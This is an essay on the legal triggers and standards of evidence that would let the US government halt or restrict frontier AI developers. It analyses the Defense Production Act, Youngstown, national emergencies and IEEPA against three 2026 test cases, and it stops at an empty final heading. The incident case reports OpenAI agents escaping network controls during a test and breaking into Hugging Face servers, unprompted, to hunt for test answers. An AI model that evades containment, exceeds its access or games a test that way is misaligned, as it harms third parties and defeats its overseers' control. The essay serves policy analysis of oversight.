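# Legal triggers and standards of evidence for emergency government intervention in frontier AI development

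## What must be shown before a government may act, and three cases to test it on

Emergency powers let officials act faster, or go further, than ordinary law allows once a stated condition holds. Governments have used them in wars, epidemics, strikes and banking crises. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that wanted to halt, restrict or take over a frontier developer's work at short notice would have to find an emergency power in existing law or pass a new one. That law would set a trigger, which is the condition that must exist before officials may act, and a standard of evidence, which is how well they must show that the condition exists.

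When a government may intervene in frontier AI development became a practical question in 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's servers. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a slower pace of development, and that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that makes such decisions difficult. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A legislature can settle this dilemma in advance by defining what triggers intervention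 and what standard of evidence the government must meet.

### Six questions every emergency power answers

Whatever the country or the danger, the rules for an emergency power must specify six things: what must be true before anyone may use it, how well the official must show this, who decides, what that person may order, how long the order lasts, and who can review it.

The Taft–Hartley Act, an American labour law of 1947, covers all six questions fairly briefly. The trigger is a strike or threatened strike, across all or much of an industry, that would imperil national health or safety. The president can appoint a board of inquiry if, in his opinion, a strike fits that description. After the board reports, he may direct the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an injunction, which the judge can grant only after finding that the strike does fit. The injunction stops the strike for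 up to 80 days, and the losing side can appeal. One power can thus carry two standards of evidence, a loose one for starting the process and a stricter one for issuing a binding order.

Leaving an answer blank carries some legal risk. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down President Roosevelt's ban on interstate trade in oil pumped beyond state quotas, because Congress had given him the power without saying when to use it. American courts have very rarely relied on that ground since, but the complaint still comes up. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the Commerce Department letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026 "standardless".

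### How well officials must show the trigger

Lawyers roughly rank standards of evidence by how strict they are. The five below are the most likely to appear in a law on AI. Criminal courts use a stricter standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, which emergency statutes hardly ever require.

| Standard | What the official must have | Where it is at home |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | Specific facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious | Police stops, opening an investigation |
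| Credible evidence | Information worth believing, though nobody has yet tested it fully | Varies from statute to statute |
| Substantial evidence | Enough for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion, even if another would not | US courts checking an agency's findings |
| Balance of probabilities ("preponderance of the evidence" in the US) | Proof that the fact is more likely true than not | Ordinary civil lawsuits |
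| Clear and convincing evidence | Proof that the fact is highly probable | In the US, committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will |

Only the balance of probabilities has a clear numerical meaning, which is a probability above 50 per cent. The US Supreme Court has refused to put a percentage on "probable cause", the standard for an arrest, and judges would not all give the same figures for the other standards. "Credible evidence" is the loosest standard and has no settled place in the ranking, so a legislature that uses the phrase without defining it leaves the courts to do so. Standards also differ between countries. English civil courts have no counterpart to "clear and convincing evidence", because the House of Lords held in 2008 that civil cases have a single standard, the balance of probabilities.

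The standard of review, which is separate from the standard of evidence, governs how closely a court later checks the official's finding. People often confuse the two, partly because "substantial evidence" can refer to either. *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) shows the difference. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had barred a fund manager from his business for fraud. He argued that the Commission should have had clear and convincing evidence, but the Supreme Court held that a preponderance was enough, meaning the Commission had to believe that fraud was more likely than not. A court reviewing such a finding checks only whether the record holds substantial evidence, enough for a reasonable person to have reached it, so a judge who thinks the agency got the facts slightly wrong must still uphold the order. For a halt order, meaning a binding government order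 to stop training, running or offering an AI model, a strict standard of evidence combined with a lenient standard of review leaves most of the decision with the official.

The wording of the trigger can matter more than either standard. Suppose experts agree that a model has a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If the trigger is that the model "will cause" catastrophic harm, an official who must show this on the balance of probabilities fails, because 5 per cent is far below 50. If the trigger is that the model "poses a serious risk" of such harm, the official need only show that the risk probably exists and that 5 per cent counts as serious. The change in wording reverses the result even though the standard is the same. Any proposal with a demanding standard of evidence therefore needs checking for words such as *may*, *could* and *risk of*, which determine what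 the evidence has to prove.

Different standards of proof are usually justified by the different amounts of harm that mistakes do. If wrongly halting a model does society 1 unit of harm and wrongly leaving it running does 9, then acting is worthwhile on average once the probability of danger passes 1/(1+9), or 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the break-even point is 50 per cent, which is roughly why ordinary lawsuits use the balance of probabilities. Committing a person to hospital takes away their liberty, so the Supreme Court required stronger proof than that. Nobody has credible figures for the harm done by either kind of mistake in frontier AI. The arithmetic can still help locate disagreements, because two people who read the evidence about a model in the same way can want very different standards if they disagree about how much harm a mistaken halt would do.

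### What an order can reach

"Stopping AI" can mean several orders that would bind different people and need different legal authority. An order to halt training prevents a developer from making a new model or improving one it has, but leaves finished models running. An order to halt internal use stops a company's own staff and software from using a model, whether or not it is ever released to the public. An order against public release keeps a model from customers but may leave it in use inside the company.

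These differences are large in practice. A law that applies only when a developer offers a model to the public would miss what worries people about both the July break-in and AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of developing AI. An unreleased research model drove most of the break-in, so a ban on public release would not have affected it. The models behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic are also unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of an outside investigation.

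A government can also compel a company to supply something, such as computing capacity, access to a model or the results of safety tests. A statute that lets the government make a company act does not obviously let it make the company stop. The most severe measure is seizure, where the state takes control of the business itself, perhaps leaving its managers in place. President Truman seized the American steel industry in this way in 1952, and the ruling in the lawsuit that followed still governs how far a president can go without Congress.

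### The Steel Seizure case

In the spring of 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the United Steelworkers threatened to strike against the major steel producers. President Truman believed that a stoppage of any length would badly disrupt defence contractors. He could have used the Taft–Hartley procedure, but Congress had passed that Act over his veto, and he blamed the companies for the crisis more than the union. On 8 April he announced that the government was taking over the mills and that their existing managers would keep running them under federal direction. The companies' lawyers were at a judge's home within half an hour of the end of his speech.

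On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to take the mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power had to come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a power of seizure when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act. On Black's reasoning, better proof that a strike would hurt the war effort would not have made the seizure lawful.

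Courts today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential action into three categories. When a president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, his authority is greatest, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where he has only his independent powers and the outcome is uncertain. When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no power over the matter. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category.

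Applied to AI, Jackson's categories make the existence of a statute matter at least as much as the strength of the evidence. A president who halts a training run under an Act that plainly allows it has the strongest legal position. If no Act addresses the matter, he is in Jackson's "zone of twilight", where his authority is uncertain. If Congress had debated a shutdown power and voted it down, a developer's lawyers would surely cite the refusal, as the steel companies cited Taft–Hartley, though it is harder to say how much weight a court would give a failed bill. Jackson also warned judges not to confuse the validity of a power with the worth of the cause it serves, and judges faced with a frightening model would be at serious risk of doing so.

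*Youngstown* did not rule out every emergency seizure without a statute. Justice Tom Clark thought that a president had some inherent power in grave and imperative emergencies, but he voted against Truman because Congress had supplied procedures that Truman could have used. Justice Harold Burton left the question open for more extreme circumstances. A government lawyer defending an AI seizure without a statute would start from those two opinions and would need facts much more alarming than a steel strike.

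### The incident case: the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several OpenAI models were taking an internal cybersecurity test in July, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI puts on its public products. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were looking for answers to the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. No human had directed them to attack anyone. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data and called the incident a "warning shot".

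The evidence available to an outside official went from thin to overwhelming in less than a week, and it became overwhelming only once the danger was passing. The agents were executing commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but the official would not have known who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. When OpenAI disclosed its role to the public on 21 July, it had already begun shutting down the test runs.

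In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. If a regulator had known of them before the breach, they might have amounted to reason to suspect.

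Two outside organizations, METR (a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do) and the research firm Redwood Research, checked part of this account in a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the evidence for the missed signals of May and June is mostly OpenAI's own. No one can now reasonably dispute that these agents broke in. But a halt order would have to rest on a claim about what they or their successors would do next, which a past incident supports but does not prove.

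### The capability case: GPT-6 Astra

In the capability case, nothing has gone wrong yet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks of every severity on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

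OpenAI's statements about whether its model GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities grew stronger over less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule them out. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met it, and *Path to Astra* (2026) made Astra the first model to be designated Critical. In law, "cannot rule out" is a very weak finding. Without specific support it falls below even reason to suspect, but here test results and expert opinion supported it. The September finding appears to meet the balance of probabilities or a higher standard.

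The evidence behind it was fairly concrete. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

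An official who wanted to halt the release could have cited this finding from the developer itself, but the same document also gave reasons to let it proceed. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, it never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while its predecessor, running without its production safeguards, had tried in 56 per cent of the tests. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until 28 August, and planned to give the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first.

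The outcome therefore depends on the legal trigger. If a government must show only that a model has a dangerous capability, OpenAI's own statements come close to proving it. If it must show that releasing the model would endanger the public, the safeguards also matter, and the dispute would be over the 8.5 per cent of requests that got past them. OpenAI made both findings itself, so a government without its own testers would find it hard to accept one and dispute the other.

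### The trend case: AI research at Anthropic

The trend case concerns the growing share of AI research done by AI, rather than a break-in or a single alarming model. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that this level rose from under 1 per cent of the work in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a stronger successor and people lose the ability to keep up.

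The index has obvious weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic designed it and used it to measure its own work. There is no standard method for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company acknowledged the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI work. The share of work that Claude leads could also rise without progress speeding up, because Claude might be taking over tasks that were never the bottleneck.

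Anthropic has a separate test for the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the company's safety policy, which sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when the cause is plausibly the automation of AI research rather than, say, more computing power. The required rate is numerical, but "expect" and "plausibly" set a standard of evidence far below proof. By early November, Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration, but it told prospective investors that month, in the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

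Outsiders judged Anthropic to be closer to the threshold, or past it. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) had not caused it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more guarded about the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It rated catastrophic risk as low and called it "plausible" that the company had already passed its early-warning threshold.

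A twofold acceleration lies inside METR's interval, a little above the central estimate. An official with these figures would have ample reason to suspect such an acceleration, but the odds would be close to even on the balance of probabilities, and the evidence would not be clear and convincing. Many emergency triggers also require harm to be imminent, and even a firm finding that progress had doubled in speed would not show when harm was close.

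The official would also have trouble seeing the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much", and he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

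## The Defense Production Act: compelling a company and stopping one

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to get steel, aluminium and weapons to the army ahead of civilian buyers. Few American statutes let a president give private companies such direct orders. President Biden used the Act to make AI developers report on their models, and President Trump's defence secretary threatened to use it to make one developer supply the military. The Act's trigger is easy to meet, but it is much less clear that the Act can halt a company's work.

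### The tests in the statute

Title I of the Act gives the president two powers, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. With a priority order, he can require a company to put a government contract ahead of its other work, and to accept the contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. With an allocation order, he can direct where materials, services and facilities go, on whatever conditions he chooses. For both, he must deem the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Because of the "or", an order can be appropriate without being necessary. The word "deems" leaves the judgement to the president, and the section sets no standard of evidence.

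Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" several times since 1950, and it does little to narrow the trigger. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities, emergency preparedness, and the protection of critical infrastructure. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, keeps the current list of programmes that qualify. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health, so the definition would cover defending power grids against AI-run cyberattacks. It would not cover protecting people from AI in general unless an official tied the danger to one of the listed programmes.

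In 1953 Congress added a stricter test for using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the normal civilian supply so badly that it causes appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for the general distribution of "material", so an order to one company about one data centre may need neither, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition on Title I as a whole.

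The findings can also be very brief. In March 2020 President Trump found in a single sentence that the health and medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the criteria. He gave no figures for the shortage and let the health secretary add other items later.

A government unsure of its evidence would start with Title VII of the Act, which lets it demand information. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Since 2003 this power has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has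 adequate data. They need not show that the company did anything wrong or that its product is dangerous. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. For a frontier developer, the risk of its executives going to prison would matter much more than the fine.

If a company disobeys an order under the Act, the president can ask a court for an injunction. The court must grant it if he shows that the company has violated the Act or is about to, and he does not have to prove danger.

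### How long the powers last

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Its temporary powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but a stopgap spending law extended them to 11 December. The extension appears in an August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). He used the Act again on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

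The powers could lapse again because Congress has yet to agree on the spending bills due by the December deadline, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. During the last lapse, in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The power to demand information, however, continues by its own wording for two years after the rest of the Act ends.

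A bill in the House, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and narrow the conditions for using Title I. The president could use that title, including to give orders to an AI developer, only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public-health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026.

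### Reporting in 2023 and a threat in 2026

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used only the Act's power to collect information. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

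The order gave nobody the power to stop a training run, however alarming a report might have been. Critics still objected that a law about production did not cover safety reporting, and no court ruled on this. Rozenshtein (2026) recalled in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called even this use of the Act "overreach".

The Trump administration then threatened to use the much more coercive Title I. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei that he would invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. He instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its role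 as a federal supplier, so the courts have not settled what Title I can demand of an AI developer.

### The same model on new terms, or a different model

Rozenshtein wrote before the deadline, and his analysis depends on what the Pentagon would have ordered. It might have wanted the existing Claude without the restrictions in the contract, or a Claude retrained by Anthropic to remove the restrictions built into the model. The difference matters because it is unsettled whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not already make. Some federal agencies have assumed it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and did not. Commerce Department rules also let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

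If the Pentagon had wanted only the existing model, its best argument would have been that the product stays the same, because Claude would have the same weights and abilities and only the terms of sale would differ. The allocation power also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate, which could include removing Anthropic's restrictions.

Anthropic's best reply would have been that the restrictions are part of the service. It offers nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government would be ordering a new product. Anthropic could also have cited the major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court had just used that doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein thought that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government,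 but that neither side was sure to win.

Anthropic would have had a better case against an order to retrain its model, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have replied that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compares a retraining order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the FBI's request because Congress had chosen not to grant such a power. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in the courts' other powers, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could also have argued that the First Amendment protects its training choices as expression, which remains an open question.

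The same distinction would limit a government that wanted a model made safer. An order to hand over an existing model for testing is close to the Act's ordinary use. But if the government ordered a company to retrain the model to remove a dangerous skill, the company could object, as Anthropic could have objected to the Pentagon, that the government was demanding a product the company does not make.

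### The wartime order that closed the gold mines

Title I does not expressly let the president forbid an activity because it is dangerous. To halt one, the president would have to use the allocation power to take away something the activity needs. The government did this to most of an industry during the Second World War.

In October 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the wartime economy, ordered all but the smallest gold mines to close. Gold had little military use, and the copper mines were badly short of miners and machinery. The gold mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty to stop all other work except what was needed to keep them safe and in repair. The order lasted until the summer of 1945. The Board's authority came from a wartime statute that let the president allocate scarce materials. Congress reused that language almost word for word in the Defense Production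 Act.

Mine owners sued for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Court of Claims agreed that it had taken the mines. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The government had only wanted to stop the mines from using labour and machinery that the war needed elsewhere, and it had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of their equipment. The Court added that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant compared with the loss of life and freedom that war demands. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought closing a mine completely had the same practical effect as temporarily taking it over.

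### Moving computers away from a training run

To stop a training run under Title I, a president would announce that a defence programme needed the computing capacity and order the data centre's operator to provide it. Title I is worded broadly enough to allow this, since AI chips are materials, data centres are facilities, and rented computing is a service. The Commerce Department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out several types of allocation order that companies must accept. One type, a directive, can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item or divert its facilities to another purpose, which, read alone, comes very close to a halt order.

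Other parts of the same rules would also be obstacles. Commerce's stated policy is to use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet a defence need, or when they would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. The department also undertakes to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with an order aimed at one developer. It could change these rules, but the statute would still require an allocation to promote the national defence. In 1942 the copper mines really were short of men and equipment, but if officials wanted to stop a run because the model frightened them, and no defence programme needed the chips, the developer would call the shortage a pretext. Judges rarely look behind an official's stated reason, but in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the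 explanation contrived.

The government could try to use Title I without a shortage. Its lawyers would argue that protecting critical infrastructure is part of the national defence, and that denying computers to a model that could attack it promotes that defence. The text can be read this way, but the reading would turn a law for managing scarce supplies into a general power to ban dangerous activities. A court applying the major questions doctrine would probably reject it.

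Even a valid order might not stop a training run. A developer with computing capacity at several sites could move the run, so the government would have to find every suitable cluster and include it in an order. The priority power also excludes employment contracts, so officials could not use it to reassign the developer's researchers.

The government also could not count on halting a run without paying the developer. If its order left the computers idle, *Central Eureka* would support a refusal to pay. If the government used the computers itself, the developer could cite *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931). During the First World War, the government requisitioned the output of a power company at Niagara Falls, and a paper mill lost the water it had a right to draw. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's property and owed it compensation. A president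 who justified the order by saying that the military needed the chips would be under pressure to use them, which would make the government more likely to owe compensation.

The developer could also argue that it had lost more than the mine owners, because gold left in the ground in 1942 was still there in 1945, whereas a frontier model withheld for three years would have lost most of its commercial value. The Court's remarks about wartime sacrifice would also carry less weight in peacetime. The Act does at least protect a company from damages claims if it breaks customer contracts in order to obey.

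### The lapsed power to requisition

The original Act also let the president take property. Under Title II, he could requisition equipment and supplies, and the facilities needed to make them, if the defence need was immediate and could not be met from another source, and if he had exhausted all other means of obtaining them on fair terms. He also had to pay just compensation. This was a far stricter trigger than the one in Title I. President Truman did not use this power when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and his lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

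The Act therefore gives the government no authority to take ownership or control of a frontier developer. Officials can require a company to fill government orders first and may be able to direct how it allocates its capacity. If a president seized a developer and cited the Act, *Youngstown* would make the seizure very hard to defend, because Congress had created a seizure power, limited it and then allowed it to lapse.

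Another law, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still gives the president a narrow power to seize a company's plant if the company refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. That might help a government whose supplier refuses to deliver, but it is no use against a developer that refuses to stop work.

### What the Act could do in the three test cases

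After the break-in at Hugging Face, officials could have used the Act's information power to get a fuller account than the public received. A subpoena could have reached beyond the week that METR and Redwood Research examined, to the missed warnings of May and June. Officials would have had to tie their inquiry to administering the Act, for instance by studying threats to critical infrastructure. But to stop the test runs, they would have needed either a defence use for the computers or the bolder reading of the allocation power.

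The Act would have been most useful with GPT-6 Astra. A priority order for early access would cover something OpenAI already makes, and government specialists could then test the model or use it to find flaws in critical systems. Blocking the public release would be harder. The president could try to allocate Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to defenders of critical infrastructure. If those functions counted as a "material", he would first have to find that they were scarce. Because OpenAI can copy its software without limit, he would have to argue that the computing capacity to run it was scarce.

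To examine the trend at Anthropic, officials could demand the evidence that the company redacted from METR's assessment. The Act generally bars the government from publishing confidential information it obtains this way, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This would partly address Anthropic's concern that disclosure could help other developers. To slow the research itself, the government would have to allocate computing capacity away from the company for as long as the worry lasted, on the ground that defence programmes needed it, and proof that AI research had doubled in speed would not establish that need.

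## Declaring a national emergency in the United States

The president can use the Defense Production Act in ordinary times, but many of his broader powers require him to declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. He does not have to prove anything to declare one, but each statute that the declaration makes available has its own conditions. Two statutes associated with national emergencies might seem to apply to an AI developer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in property with a foreign connection, and section 706 of the Communications Act lets him close communications facilities.

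### A declaration without a definition

The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. The president must name the statutes he intends to use, but he needs no particular evidence and no one else's agreement. A declaration gives him access to more than 130 powers, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. These include powers to restrict travel and control domestic industrial production.

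An emergency lapses after a year unless the president notifies Congress that it continues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The president can renew it any number of times without showing that the danger persists. A June 2026 draft of the *Article One Act* from Rep. Roy's office would require Congress to approve each renewal.

Congress has little control over a national emergency once it begins. The U.S. Code requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Both houses have treated this as permission to vote rather than a duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023). The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not bypass the president in this way, and Congress now needs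 a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither house reached the two-thirds majority needed to override him. In February 2026 the House tried to end another emergency, which he had used as the basis for tariffs on Canadian goods, with *H. J. Res. 72* (2026).

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

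Most American economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president can use these powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's economy, foreign policy or national security that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president must also declare an emergency over that particular threat, and cannot rely on one declared over a different threat.

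Once the president has declared a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the president to investigate, regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". IEEPA sets no standard of evidence for the threat, and it lets officials block property while they are still investigating. In 2006 the Treasury used this power to freeze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity that it suspected of funding Hamas. A federal judge ruled three years later that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and required probable cause. A developer whose model the Treasury blocked on suspicion would cite that ruling, although it does not bind other courts.

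IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020, President Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA because of its Chinese owner. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions after finding that they probably violated the exemption, since TikTok's users share films, photographs and other such materials.

No court has settled whether the exemption covers an AI model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and treats Fable and its outputs as "arguably informational materials". One company has made that argument in a lawsuit against the order. The Treasury, however, applies the exemption only to materials that exist before the transaction, such as a finished book, so it may not cover an answer that a model composes on request.

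### Looking for a foreign element

IEEPA is poorly suited to a danger that arises inside an American laboratory because the law requires two foreign links. The threat must come substantially from abroad, and a foreign party must have an interest in the property that the president wants to control. Frontier developers have many foreign connections, but most of these satisfy only the property requirement.

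The government could argue that foreign shareholders have an indirect interest in an AI developer's models. SoftBank, a Japanese company, has a stake in OpenAI, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has one in Anthropic. The government would cite a 2002 appeals court ruling on Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. The court held that foreigners could have an interest in the charity's money because they stood to benefit from it, even though the charity legally owned it. A developer would answer that shareholders own shares in a company, not the company's property. Even if the government won that argument, SoftBank's investment would not make Japan the source of the danger.

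Foreign users provide a stronger link. A subscription sold in Berlin is a transaction with a foreign customer, and if officials feared that foreign spies or criminals would misuse the model, the threat would also come from abroad. This would justify cutting off foreign users, but not stopping a training run or keeping the model from Americans. In practice, Americans could still lose access. When the Commerce Department used export-control law in June to deny foreign nationals access to Fable and Mythos, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

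If hackers working for a foreign government stole a model's weights, the threat would have a foreign source. The president could sanction the thieves and anyone who did business with them. To halt the developer's work, he would have to argue that the hackers would steal each improvement too, and that stopping the work would help deal with the theft. He would also have to show a foreign interest in the developer's property, and stealing a copy of a model does not obviously give the thief an interest in the original.

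Presidents have already used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to address foreign threats involving AI. In August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over the progress of rival countries, chiefly China, in sensitive technologies including AI. The Treasury then restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Biden's AI order of October 2023 relied on an older emergency over foreign cyberattacks when it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Neither measure stopped an American developer from training a model.

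The Harvard essay considers one other existing emergency, which President Trump declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American communications technology. That emergency would be a poor basis for an order against Fable because it was designed to control imports and requires officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries.

### The tariff ruling

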